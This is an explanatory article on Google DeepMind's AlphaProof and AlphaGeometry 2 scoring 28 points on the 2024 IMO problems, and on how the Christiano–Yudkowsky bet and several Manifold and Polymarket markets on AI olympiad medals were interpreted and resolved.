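# AlphaProof's 2024 olympiad silver and the disputes over how prediction markets on AI and the IMO should resolve

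## The olympiad, the 2022 bet and how prediction markets settle

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. It began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams of up to six from more than a hundred countries. AI researchers have treated an IMO gold medal as a target for machines since at least 2019, and forecasters have bet on when a machine would win one. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's problems, one point short of gold.

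Traders on prediction markets then argued over whether such a result counted. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is read as a probability. Traders also argued over a public bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of the argument concerned rules and wordings from 2019 to 2022.

### Problems, marks and medals

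Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may use only writing and drawing instruments. They hand in written proofs, each marked out of seven, for a maximum total of 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), a preview of that year's contest by a research group that tracks AI progress.

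The team's leader and deputy mark every script, and coordinators from the host country mark it independently. Both use a marking scheme approved by the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair. The two sides then meet to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7, and any dispute they cannot settle goes to the Jury. No AI has been an official contestant, so a "gold-level" score means one that would have earned a human a gold medal.

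Gold has no fixed pass mark because the Jury chooses the medal cutoffs after the marks are in. No more than half the contestants can get a medal, unless the Jury votes by two-thirds to exceed that limit, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold. The ratio is approximate because everybody on the same score gets the same medal. According to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), Jury members have since 2015 voted on charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the scores behind them, which makes it harder for them to favour their own students. In 2024 they chose cutoffs that gave 58 golds, 123 silvers and 145 bronzes. They could also have chosen a higher gold cutoff, which would have given 46 golds.

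The score a machine needs for gold therefore depends on how that year's students did and on a vote. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. Humans and AI systems find different problems hard, so gold is easier for a machine when the problems happen to suit machines but defeat students. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven.

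### The IMO Grand Challenge

On 7 September 2019, Leonardo de Moura announced a formal version of the target in *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019), a thread in the Lean community's chat. De Moura created Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check each step. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, another founder of the challenge, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that he saw IMO problems as the hardest kind that smart people can learn to solve with some reliability.

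The IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI that would have won gold had it been a human competitor. The AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a formal proof that Lean can check within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a human solution. It gets no partial credit. It has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power, and cannot query the Internet. Its developers must release it as open source, in a form that others can easily reproduce, before the first day of the contest.

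Without partial credit, a machine scores either seven or zero on each problem, so it needs four complete solutions to reach a gold cutoff of 28 and five to reach a cutoff of 29.

The founders labelled all of this "only a preliminary proposal". By May 2021 Selsam had come to think that the heart of the project was simply to ask whether a computer could win gold and what it would take (Lean community, 2021). Four years later a participant in another thread remarked that nobody had ever officially established the rules (Lean community, 2025). Forecasters who wanted a ready-made definition borrowed selectively from this draft. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a market on the 2025 contest, kept the human time limits but let the AI work in ordinary or formal language, and added a one-month deadline for reporting the result.

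### Who decides how a market comes out

Resolving a market means deciding how its question came out, which determines who gets paid. On Manifold, a site that uses mainly play money called mana, anyone can create a market, and the creator resolves it. Manifold tells creators to set clear criteria in advance but lets them use their own judgment. They can choose YES, NO or a percentage in between. Moderators and staff can also resolve a market to N/A, which cancels it and returns traders' mana.

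Manifold's moderators overturn a market creator's resolution only in exceptional cases. Under the site's guide for moderators, they can correct a resolution if everyone agrees that it contradicts the written criteria. If the criteria leave room for interpretation and the creator's reading can be defended, "even if poorly", a moderator may comment but must not change the resolution. When the creator has gone quiet and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on a reading, or they cancel the market. When the bet was made in 2022, Manifold did not yet enforce resolutions and listed "Nothing" as the consequence of an incorrect one.

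On Polymarket, where people trade in cryptocurrency, no market creator has the final say over how a market resolves. The written rules take precedence over the market's title, and anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, the market resolves, and each winning token pays $1 while each losing token pays nothing. A challenger has to post an equal bond, and the challenge triggers a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, the outcome is decided by a vote among holders of UMA, the token of a separate protocol that Polymarket uses for settlement. Debate takes a day or two and the vote about two days more. Polymarket may publish a clarification after trading has begun, but it cannot change "the fundamental intent of the question".

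When a prediction market's wording is loose, traders have to forecast both the event and how the rules will be interpreted. On Manifold, one person usually interprets them, while on Polymarket a majority of token holders can decide, even if they have no connection to whoever wrote the rules.

### The bet and its two wordings

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the IMO grew out of a larger one about how abruptly AI will transform the world. In an autumn 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated an essay in which Christiano had predicted a gradual "takeoff", with world output doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky replied that a technology can have nearly all the ingredients of its successor and almost none of the impact, so steady technical progress need not have steady effects on the world.

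In the comments that November, Christiano pressed for numbers that people could check later. Theorem proving came up because Yudkowsky suspected he was the more optimistic of the two about it. Christiano first guessed that the Grand Challenge was well over five years away. He gave it about a 1% chance of being met in 2024, and then less than a 4% chance of being met by the end of 2025. A commenter pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%.

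Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very impressive theorem prover might do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and in the remaining two he could imagine a machine winning it. He had underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold, and he doubled his estimate to 8%. The change came from a few hours with old exam papers rather than any new AI result, which suggests that his original estimate was not very firm.

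The bet took its final form in February 2022, shortly after OpenAI reported that it had formally solved some olympiad problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano estimated the chance that an AI "made before the IMO" would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 under the Grand Challenge's time controls. He gave his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. After an email exchange, he treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

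Yudkowsky had not used those words, however. When he noticed the open-source rule, he had objected that a "foolish little real-world obstacle" like that could make the proposition false even if the ability existed. He restated his forecast as more than 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and suggested that a test on past IMO problems held out of the training data could show it. Christiano did not care about open-sourcing either, so that condition dropped out, but their wordings still differed on timing. If a laboratory finished a system in October 2025 and it then solved five of that July's problems, the result would count under Yudkowsky's wording but not under Christiano's. Allowing past papers widens the gap further, because a system gets many chances at an easy year and somebody has to judge whether it has already seen the answers.

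Christiano quoted both versions in his post without reconciling them, and returned to the discrepancy only in a 2025 clarification. Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, had meanwhile built a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It reproduces both wordings and resolves YES if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded, as eventually happened. Chen therefore didn't have to choose a definition, but the looser reading could settle the market if Yudkowsky claimed victory on it. Early prices were far from either forecast. One trader reported betting the market down from 58% to 40% and complained that the mana would be stuck there for years, which is a reason to be careful about reading a long-dated price as a probability.

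### The hardest-problem rule

Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. He would have liked to pick that problem after seeing each paper, but he thought it better to commit to a procedure. He would count problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case he would use problem 3 instead. These exceptions steer the choice away from geometry, most of which he thought software could solve without any AI, and towards combinatorics, where problems tend not to fit any standard method. This forecast was closer to what he believed than the one about gold, which depended too much on luck because there were four attempts and a paper might be easy.

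The rule also leaves room for luck. One commenter noted that the Jury chooses problems that are hard for people, and that a suitable tool in Lean could solve problem 3 from 2005, an inequality, in one line. He would have put a higher probability on AI solving the hardest problem than on it winning gold. Christiano partly agreed. He guessed that there was about a 10% chance that an inequality of this type would be the hardest problem at some point in four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5%, more than the 4% he had given to the whole event. He kept his 4% estimate and said it would be fair to count it against him if he lost that way.

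A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, thought instead that gold was a much easier target. This commenter argued that a specialised program might score 35 points on the five easier problems of the 2015 paper but have no hope on problem 6, which was combinatorics. Christiano agreed that gold was easier but thought the difference in difficulty was smaller.

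### What a win was worth

The stakes were credibility. Christiano scored the bet in bits, by comparing the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever actually happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If none did, the relevant figures are the probabilities of no gold, 92% and 84%, and Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit,

which he rounded to an eighth. For an observer who had trusted them equally, one bit means giving Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, while 0.13 bit means giving Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. It would take nearly eight wins of Christiano's kind to cancel one of Yudkowsky's. The terms are fair all the same, because the small win was much the likelier one. By his own forecast each man expected to come out slightly ahead, Christiano by about 0.04 bit and Yudkowsky by about 0.05.

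A commenter thought a gold should raise people's trust in Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.05 rather than double it, and that the factor for no gold should be 1.005, given that neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. Christiano replied that his factors follow if one treats the two of them as experts in a weighted mixture. He then said there were reasons to discount them, because observers had other evidence about both men and because the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Christiano moved the passage about doubling into a footnote and wrote that he basically agreed it was "unreasonable as a prescription". That concession seems right, since the one bit correctly scores the two forecasts but is a poor measure of the worldviews behind them.

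He committed himself to much larger changes in his own beliefs. A gold would move his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each shift roughly doubles the odds. He would also conclude that his error bars had been too narrow. If the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, his beliefs would shift in the same direction but by less. He did not expect to learn much about trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had attracted so little investment that there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

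Christiano promised none of these updates for a silver or a bronze, and Yudkowsky would get no credit for one unless he made a separate prediction about the lower medals. Christiano had always thought them much more likely than gold. He put their chance at roughly 20%, a figure he said he had hardly considered.

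## How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached 28 points in 2024

Google DeepMind divided the 2024 problems between two systems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, worked on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry. The company explained them only briefly in July 2024, and outsiders guessed at the rest. Its researchers published a paper on AlphaGeometry 2 in February 2025. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published a paper on AlphaProof in Nature that November, correcting some of the guesses.

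Problem 6 was the hardest one that AlphaProof solved, and people argued about it most. The olympiad coach Evan Chen reproduces the wording in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024). A function f from rational numbers to rational numbers is "aquaesulian" if, for every pair of rational numbers p and q, at least one of these equations holds:

f(p + f(q)) = f(p) + q  or  f(q + f(p)) = f(q) + p.

Contestants had to show that, for some integer c, the sum f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for every such function, and to find the smallest possible c, which is 2. The function f(x) = ⌊x⌋ − {x}, the whole part of x minus its fractional part, gives two values, because f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 when it isn't. The harder part is to prove that no aquaesulian function gives more than two.

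### Translating the problems by hand

AlphaProof takes its problems in Lean, so people first had to translate the contest problems. DeepMind had a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, that could translate problems automatically, and used it to prepare training material. A mistranslated training problem is still useful for practice, as the blog essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out, but a mistranslation in the contest could have wasted days of work on the wrong problem.

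According to the essay, the DeepMind team took over a day to express problem 5 in Lean. In the problem, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of hidden monsters, and contestants must find how many attempts it needs to be sure of succeeding. A strategy is easy to talk about in ordinary language, but in Lean it has to be written as something like a function that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns the next path to try.

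Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who marked the solutions, wrote on X that people had done only the translation and the program had done the essential mathematics. Some forecasters doubted this when they saw the Lean files.

### Was AlphaProof given the answer to problem 6?

The Lean statement of problem 6 that DeepMind published specifies 2 as the least integer with the required property, whereas contestants had to find that number themselves. Commenters on Manifold concluded that the translators had given AlphaProof the answer. The same objection applied to problems 1 and 2, which also required both an answer and a proof.

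The commenters were wrong, because the published statement has the answer filled in, while AlphaProof's input left it blank. Floris van Doorn asked about this in the Lean community's chat on the day of the announcement, and Eric Wieser, who was on the AlphaProof team, confirmed it in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024). Van Doorn's example was problem 1, which asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. AlphaProof received a statement of the form "the set of all such α = ___" and had to fill in the answer, which is the even integers. An independent Lean version of problem 6, in Compfiles' *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6*, similarly leaves the solution as a separate item marked "determine".

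Gowers also answered the objection on X. He wrote that the system had generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, and had ruled out lots of them with simple counterexamples. It then worked on a small shortlist. In problem 1, for example, the guess "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, since 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues confirm that the system had to guess, in a passage that a reader quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a chat thread Wieser opened in 2025. For problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, the team gave the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model access to Python and some hand-written examples, then asked it for hundreds of candidate answers. The right answer was among the candidates every time. No person supplied the answers, though AlphaProof didn't come up with them by itself.

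Guessing the answer deserves little credit on problem 6, because almost any list of hundreds of candidates would include 2. It was harder on problem 5, where the answer is counterintuitive. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high, when asked for 300 likely answers to that problem, did not give the right one. Contestants often discover an answer while working out why it must be true, whereas AlphaProof could take each candidate in turn and try to prove or disprove it.

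### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, and each move is a Lean "tactic", a command that carries out a step such as starting an induction. The player wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. AlphaProof chooses moves with AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a tree search explores where they lead.

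A tactic can also split the goal into several smaller ones, all of which need proofs. Induction, for instance, leaves a base case and an inductive step. According to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser, the search values such a split by its hardest part, so a split into one easy goal and one hopeless goal gets a low value.

The network that suggests moves is a language model, separate from the Gemini model that translates problems. Some readers in July 2024 thought the system used a language model only for translation. *AlphaProof and the IMO* summarises a talk in which Hubert said the team first trained this network on Lean's main library of mathematics, which familiarised it with the language and its common moves.

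Gemini then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, producing many versions of each. A press release carried by Nature Asia (2025) puts the total at 80 million formal statements, below the 100 million that people were discussing in July 2024. AlphaProof received the statements without proofs and had to find the proofs itself, although one guess in July 2024 was that DeepMind had translated a million human-written proofs.

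Over several weeks AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. It trained its network on each success, which let it solve harder problems. False statements were useful too, because AlphaProof could learn from disproving them.

The proofs look odd to mathematicians because the training rewarded whatever Lean accepted. Van Doorn noticed that the solution to problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument is in the base case, which leaves nothing to do in the inductive step. Kim Morrison, another participant in the thread, thought the strange syntax suggested "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" more than a language model imitating human proofs.

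### Training on the contest problems

AlphaProof kept learning during the contest through test-time reinforcement learning. For each problem, it generated variants, tried to prove or disprove them, and used its successes to adjust its network for that problem alone before returning to the original. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said in a podcast interview that the system might, for example, try a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit.

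In July 2024 Jason Rute, a regular in the Lean chat, couldn't tell whether the system had spent three days on one giant search or had also been learning. A talk by David Silver, one of the project's leaders, later made the learning loop clearer. Hubert has suggested that this learning was crucial.

### The proof of problem 6

People who solve problem 6 usually build up general facts about f. They can show, for example, that f never takes the same value twice, and that f(−f(−x)) = x. The second fact means that f has an inverse, f⁻¹(x) = −f(−x), so the sum in the question becomes

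f(r) + f(−r) = f(r) − f⁻¹(r).

The human-written Lean proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6* then assumes that this expression takes two different nonzero values and derives a contradiction. The expression can therefore take at most two values, zero and one other.

AlphaProof repeatedly applied the defining property, which produced more and more cases, and eventually dealt with them all without proving anything so general. Epoch AI describes the proof as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that nobody would want to read. The organisers' guide for markers contains seven solutions to problem 6, and none looks like AlphaProof's.

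For this reason Epoch AI found the solution less interesting than the problem's difficulty suggests. Only five contestants solved problem 6, but it is hard for people partly because they have to keep track of so much in limited time. A machine that can grind through cases for days doesn't have that difficulty. Epoch AI also argued that most mathematicians would expect such grinding to fail on most interesting problems, so AlphaProof's success probably didn't demonstrate a particularly important ability.

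That is a fair reading of the proof, but it rests on a single hard problem. On problem 2, AlphaProof found the key idea, which is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. Its argument there more or less matches one of the official solutions, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*. The same essay suggests that the grinding came from the training, which, as far as anyone outside knew, rewarded only the correctness of the final proof and not its elegance.

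Mathematicians may also find ugly proofs useful. Morrison argued that when researchers suspect a small intermediate statement is true, a machine's confirmation would help them even if they never understood its proof. This answers the doubt about usefulness better than the one about creativity. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a follow-up written after the next contest, Epoch AI still called problem 6 AlphaProof's most notable achievement.

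### Geometry in 19 seconds

AlphaGeometry 2 uses its own formal language instead of Lean. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two main parts. A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules until nothing new follows. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

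Several searches run at once with different settings. When one fails, it stores any facts it has proved about the original diagram in a shared database, where the others can use them. The language model also receives the facts the engine can already derive, those it could derive if the goal were true, and those that appear true from measuring the diagram.

The team trained the language models on about 300 million artificial theorems. It generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could from them, and traced each fact back to the points and steps needed to prove it. The team used no human-written problems as starting points, which avoids the risk that the system had already seen the exam questions. It also made the engine over 300 times faster, cutting a run from about 20 minutes to about three and a half seconds on a set of problems the engine cannot solve alone.

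Problem 4 concerns a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I. The task is to prove that two angles add up to 180°. The first AlphaGeometry could not express a sum of angles like this. AlphaGeometry 2 needed one extra point, E, placed on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. This creates pairs of similar triangles that connect the two angles, and the engine can then finish the proof by comparing angles and ratios. According to Google DeepMind, the system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

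The seven points for problem 4, the 2024 geometry problem, are the least surprising of the 28. The team turned all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal ones, of which the full system solves 42 and the engine alone solves 16. An average gold medallist would solve about 41. Later work suggests that the extra points added to diagrams are easier to find than the gap between 16 and 42 implies. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of the 30 problems on an older test, as many as the first AlphaGeometry solved. Its proposed method, which chooses points by heuristics, solved problem 4 within 20 seconds. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that solved 44 of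 the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples.

### Four perfect scores and two zeros

| Problem | Subject | System | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | Up to three days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 | Up to three days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
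| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | Up to three days |

DeepMind gave no separate times for problems 1, 2 and 6. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that some problems took more than 60 hours, while contestants had nine hours for the whole exam.

Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions under the contest's own scoring rules. Myers had chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. Lean had already checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so the markers had less to decide than with a student's script. Gowers called the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art". The total of 28 was the highest score in the silver range, since gold began at 29.

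Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. Epoch AI thought that neither could be solved by persistent, routine work, as problem 6 could, because a solver has to understand some deeper structure before making any progress. Problem 3, for example, asks about a sequence in which, after an arbitrary start, each number is the count of times the previous one has appeared. There are few standard techniques to try on it.

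Formal proofs of these problems are also very long. Myers later wrote complete Lean solutions to both. His proof for problem 5 was longer than any IMO solution then in the two main Lean collections, and his proof for problem 3 was even longer. AlphaProof may have failed because it lacked the ideas or because it couldn't search far enough, and the proof lengths don't show which.

Christiano's hardest-problem rule also selects problem 3 for 2024, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof had therefore solved problem 6, which the fewest contestants solved, but not the problem his rule counted as hardest.

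Hubert said in his talk that AlphaProof had seemed close to proving an intermediate result for problem 3 that might earn one point, so the team let it run for an extra day. That point would have brought the total to 29, but AlphaProof made no further progress.

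## Whether the 2024 result counted under the Manifold markets' rules

A score of 28 couldn't resolve any market on gold to YES, because gold began at 29. The rules mattered for markets on bronze and silver, and for any later gold won by a system that read the problems in Lean and ran for days. They also mattered for markets that count from the first medal, such as Manifold's *How many years will pass between AI getting an IMO bronze medal*. The answer there is the number of years between an AI's first bronze or better and first perfect score, so it changes by a year depending on whether the first medal came in 2024 or 2025.

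### Van Doorn's bronze market

Floris van Doorn, who had asked in the Lean chat what exactly AlphaProof received, had to rule on the 2024 result because he had created the Manifold market *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?*. The market has a separate answer for each year from 2024 to 2030. Each answer resolves YES if any AI program can get enough points for at least a bronze at that year's contest.

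Van Doorn would defer to a neutral party, such as the organisers of the AIMO Prize for olympiad-solving AI, if one judged the performance. Otherwise he would decide, and he promised not to bet. He mainly required the developers to write and train the AI before the contest, though they could release it later. A person or a proof assistant such as Lean also had to be able to check the proof within a reasonable time.

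The original description set no limit on how long the AI could take to find a proof, so on the wording alone there was a good case for resolving YES based on the 28-point score. At one point before the ruling, Manifold traders gave 2024 a 50% chance of resolving YES.

Around New Year 2025, five months after DeepMind's announcement, van Doorn paused trading and wrote that he strongly believed 2024 should resolve NO. He took the spirit of the market to be whether the AI beats every contestant who missed a bronze, and he thought the three days AlphaProof took to find a proof gave it an unfair advantage over them. He conceded that a cluster's running time is "somewhat arbitrary" and that a bigger cluster could have finished in 9 hours, or even 4.5. But he had no doubt that DeepMind had used a lot of computing power and would have loved to report a finish within contest time. He added that DeepMind's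 employees said "silver-level performance" in their talks, and didn't say they would have won a silver medal.

He then asked for counterarguments and tagged the two main YES shareholders. The only recorded reply to his argument was "I completely agree", and he resolved 2024 as NO.

So there was little dispute, although van Doorn had in effect added a time limit after the event. The market's description now includes a summary of his comment, dated 1 January 2025, which warns that the market may resolve NO if the AI runs for several days. A YES holder could fairly have complained about the late change, but Manifold's moderators would probably have let the ruling stand, since under their guide a creator's reading of the rules only has to be defensible.

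DeepMind's phrasing is weak evidence. No AI could have won an actual medal, however fast it ran, so careful employees would have said "silver-level" in any case. On the day of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a regular in the Lean chat, had asked whether anyone could claim a silver after three days, since students would also solve far more problems in that time. Wieser joked that there were probably other requirements for a medal, such as being human and under 20.

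One of van Doorn's written conditions required training to come before the contest. AlphaProof kept training on variants of the problems during the contest, so this condition might have excluded it without any appeal to fairness, but van Doorn didn't use this argument.

### Could more computers have cut the time?

Some time limit is necessary because, as a trader on the bet's Manifold market pointed out, a program that lists every theorem of standard set theory would otherwise eventually solve all the problems. This doesn't show that the limit should be the contestants' 4.5 hours per paper.

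A commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international* (2024), a forum post about DeepMind's result, called the time objection "kind of a cop-out" because the work looked easy to divide among more machines. Another commenter thought NO would still be the correct resolution, but would have felt differently if DeepMind had divided the work.

To finish in 4.5 hours instead of 72, a system has to run 16 times faster. Extra machines speed up only the work that can be done in parallel, so they can achieve this only if the steps that must wait for others took up at most a sixteenth of the original run, or about 6%. Much of AlphaProof's work can be done in parallel, since separate machines can look for proofs of separate variants. The learning is harder to divide, because AlphaProof has to find some proofs before it can train on them, and has to train before it can search with the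 improved network. How much extra machines could shorten the three days depends on how many of these rounds it needed.

The Grand Challenge and the Manifold market on a 2025 gold both limit the hours but not the computing power, so a developer with enough money may be able to meet the time limit by using more machines. Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*, which was restricted to language models available to the public, allowed nine hours for six problems, measured as "effective serial run-time" for systems that make parallel calls. Extra machines would help a great deal if that phrase means the longest chain of calls that depend on each other, but not at all if it means the total time the calls would take one after another.

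Van Doorn's reply to his own concession seems the best argument here. DeepMind had the computers and the motive to finish in time, but still took three days. A question about 2024 concerns what an AI could do that year, and how it might have performed on a larger cluster that nobody used is poor evidence of that.

The case for NO is slightly less clear for bronze than for silver, because bronze takes far fewer points. Problems 1, 2 and 4 might have been enough for bronze if AlphaProof solved the first two quickly. DeepMind gave no separate times for those two, but Scientific American reported that some problems took more than 60 hours, which makes quick solutions to both unlikely.

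### Problems that people had translated

Van Doorn accepted formal proofs, and his ruling didn't mention that people had translated the problems. The user jack, who created the 2025 gold market, was more explicit, writing on Manifold that he definitely wanted his rules to give YES on a result like DeepMind's if it had met the time controls.

The Grand Challenge had specified from the start that problems would be stated in Lean, so it would be odd for a market that borrowed its rules to treat Lean input as cheating. One trader asked whether the bet therefore required Lean, and another replied on Manifold that Christiano would concede regardless of whether the AI worked in ordinary or formal language.

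On the other hand, contestants have to interpret the wording themselves, and a translator has choices to make. Joseph Myers described some of these choices in the Lean chat. Before the 2024 contest, he had written Lean statements for all the shortlisted problems outside geometry, and Lean solutions to a few. The statements looked different for the problems he had also solved, because he had often moved conditions into separate definitions, which made intermediate results easier to state and use.

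A translator who knows the solution could therefore give the machine a more convenient problem without revealing anything. Myers thought AI competitions would benefit from fixed translation conventions. He also noted that DeepMind put everything into a single theorem statement and avoided extra definitions, which probably left less room for this kind of help.

Problems that ask for an answer need a further safeguard, because a solver asked to find all numbers with some property could answer "all numbers with that property" and have almost nothing to prove. AlphaProof's answers, such as the even integers in problem 1, were the kind a student would give. Wieser said the team had also prevented it from giving an answer that changed the type of object in the equation. Buzzard wrote that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if humans had supplied the answers.

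Google DeepMind also tried the 2024 problems on a system that reads ordinary language, which avoided the translation question. But the company reported only that the results "showed great promise" and gave no score, so forecasters couldn't use them to resolve any market.

### Could a newer model settle the bet on old problems?

By the end of January 2025, traders on the bet's Manifold market were arguing about whether they needed to wait for the next contest. A trader called AdamK wanted someone to try o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems. Eric Neyman replied that only the 2025 contest could now produce a YES.

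AdamK pointed out that the bet covered several contests and that Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed to allow runs until the end of 2025. He thought a newer model should count if OpenAI could confirm that it had never seen the problems. He said a Metaculus question about the informatics olympiad worked this way. If a model scored gold within the time limits, he saw no point in making the two men wait another five months to acknowledge it.

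Neyman asked AdamK to suppose that o3 won gold on the 2024 paper and that no model built before the 2025 contest won gold on the 2025 paper. Neyman thought the market should plainly resolve NO in that case, since no AI built before a contest would have won gold at it. AdamK still thought his test was legitimate but agreed that the market shouldn't resolve yet if "before the IMO" was taken strictly.

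One practical reason to read the rule strictly is that, as another trader noted, a model trained after a contest may have seen both the problems and the solutions, and can easily repeat an answer from its training data. That spring a trader called pietrokc added on Manifold that solutions appear online almost the next day, often in several superficially different versions, and doubted that any company could filter them all out.

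He also thought it was unclear when a language model had been "made", because training has many stages. A company could release a model in October and say that its data stopped in May. A build date therefore protects against leaked solutions only if outsiders can verify it or trust the developer. The Grand Challenge's open-source rule would have let them verify it, but the bet's terms did not include that rule.

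Christiano replied to AdamK on Manifold that he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone, because his criterion had required an AI built before the IMO. He expected Yudkowsky to agree.

Jack's market had no build date. It required only that the AI had no access to the problems beforehand and that reliable publications reported the result within a month. Traders on Manifold saw a loophole, because a developer could try many versions of something like AlphaProof until one succeeded by chance. One of them had in mind models that are right 5% to 50% of the time. If each version independently has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

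1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Jack doubted that any number of versions of AlphaProof would have solved the combinatorics problems. If many versions together did solve them, he argued, the whole collection would count as the AI, provided that it kept to the time limit and nobody read the problems before choosing how the versions would differ. This is a sensible rule, because AlphaProof already tries huge numbers of proofs and keeps the ones that work. The failed attempts do no harm as long as the time they take counts toward the limit.

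### Christiano's 2025 clarification

Christiano set out his conditions in a long comment on the bet's Manifold market, posted in 2025, probably after the spring and no later than 12 July. His conditions required a public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The comment came almost a year after DeepMind's result and roughly six months after van Doorn's ruling, so it could not have guided anyone judging the 2024 score at the time. It shows in detail what Christiano considered a fair test.

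The rules allowed the AI to write formal proofs in any system, or proofs in ordinary language to the standard expected of contestants. If it used ordinary language, it could draft many proofs but had to choose one to submit. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he didn't want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. He would be pessimistic about a proof so unlike human work, for example in length, that nobody could tell how the Jury would treat it.

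People could translate the problems into a formal language, as long as the translation would not meaningfully help a human contestant. They could not add details, and where a problem asked for an answer, the AI had to produce it.

The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If a company gave times only for solved problems, Christiano would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems still unsolved, unless it had an explicit algorithm for dividing it differently. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly, problems 5 and 6 would each have had 2.25 hours, so a solution to either one would count if it took two hours but not if it took three.

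By this assumption AlphaProof would have needed to solve the 2024 problem 6 in 2.25 hours, and three days is 32 times as long. On the first day problem 3 stayed unsolved and used up its share. If the quicker of the other two problems took t₁ hours and the slower took t₂, both would count only if

t₁ ≤ 1.5 and t₂ ≤ 2.25 − t₁/2.

If one of them took an hour, for example, the other could take at most an hour and three-quarters.

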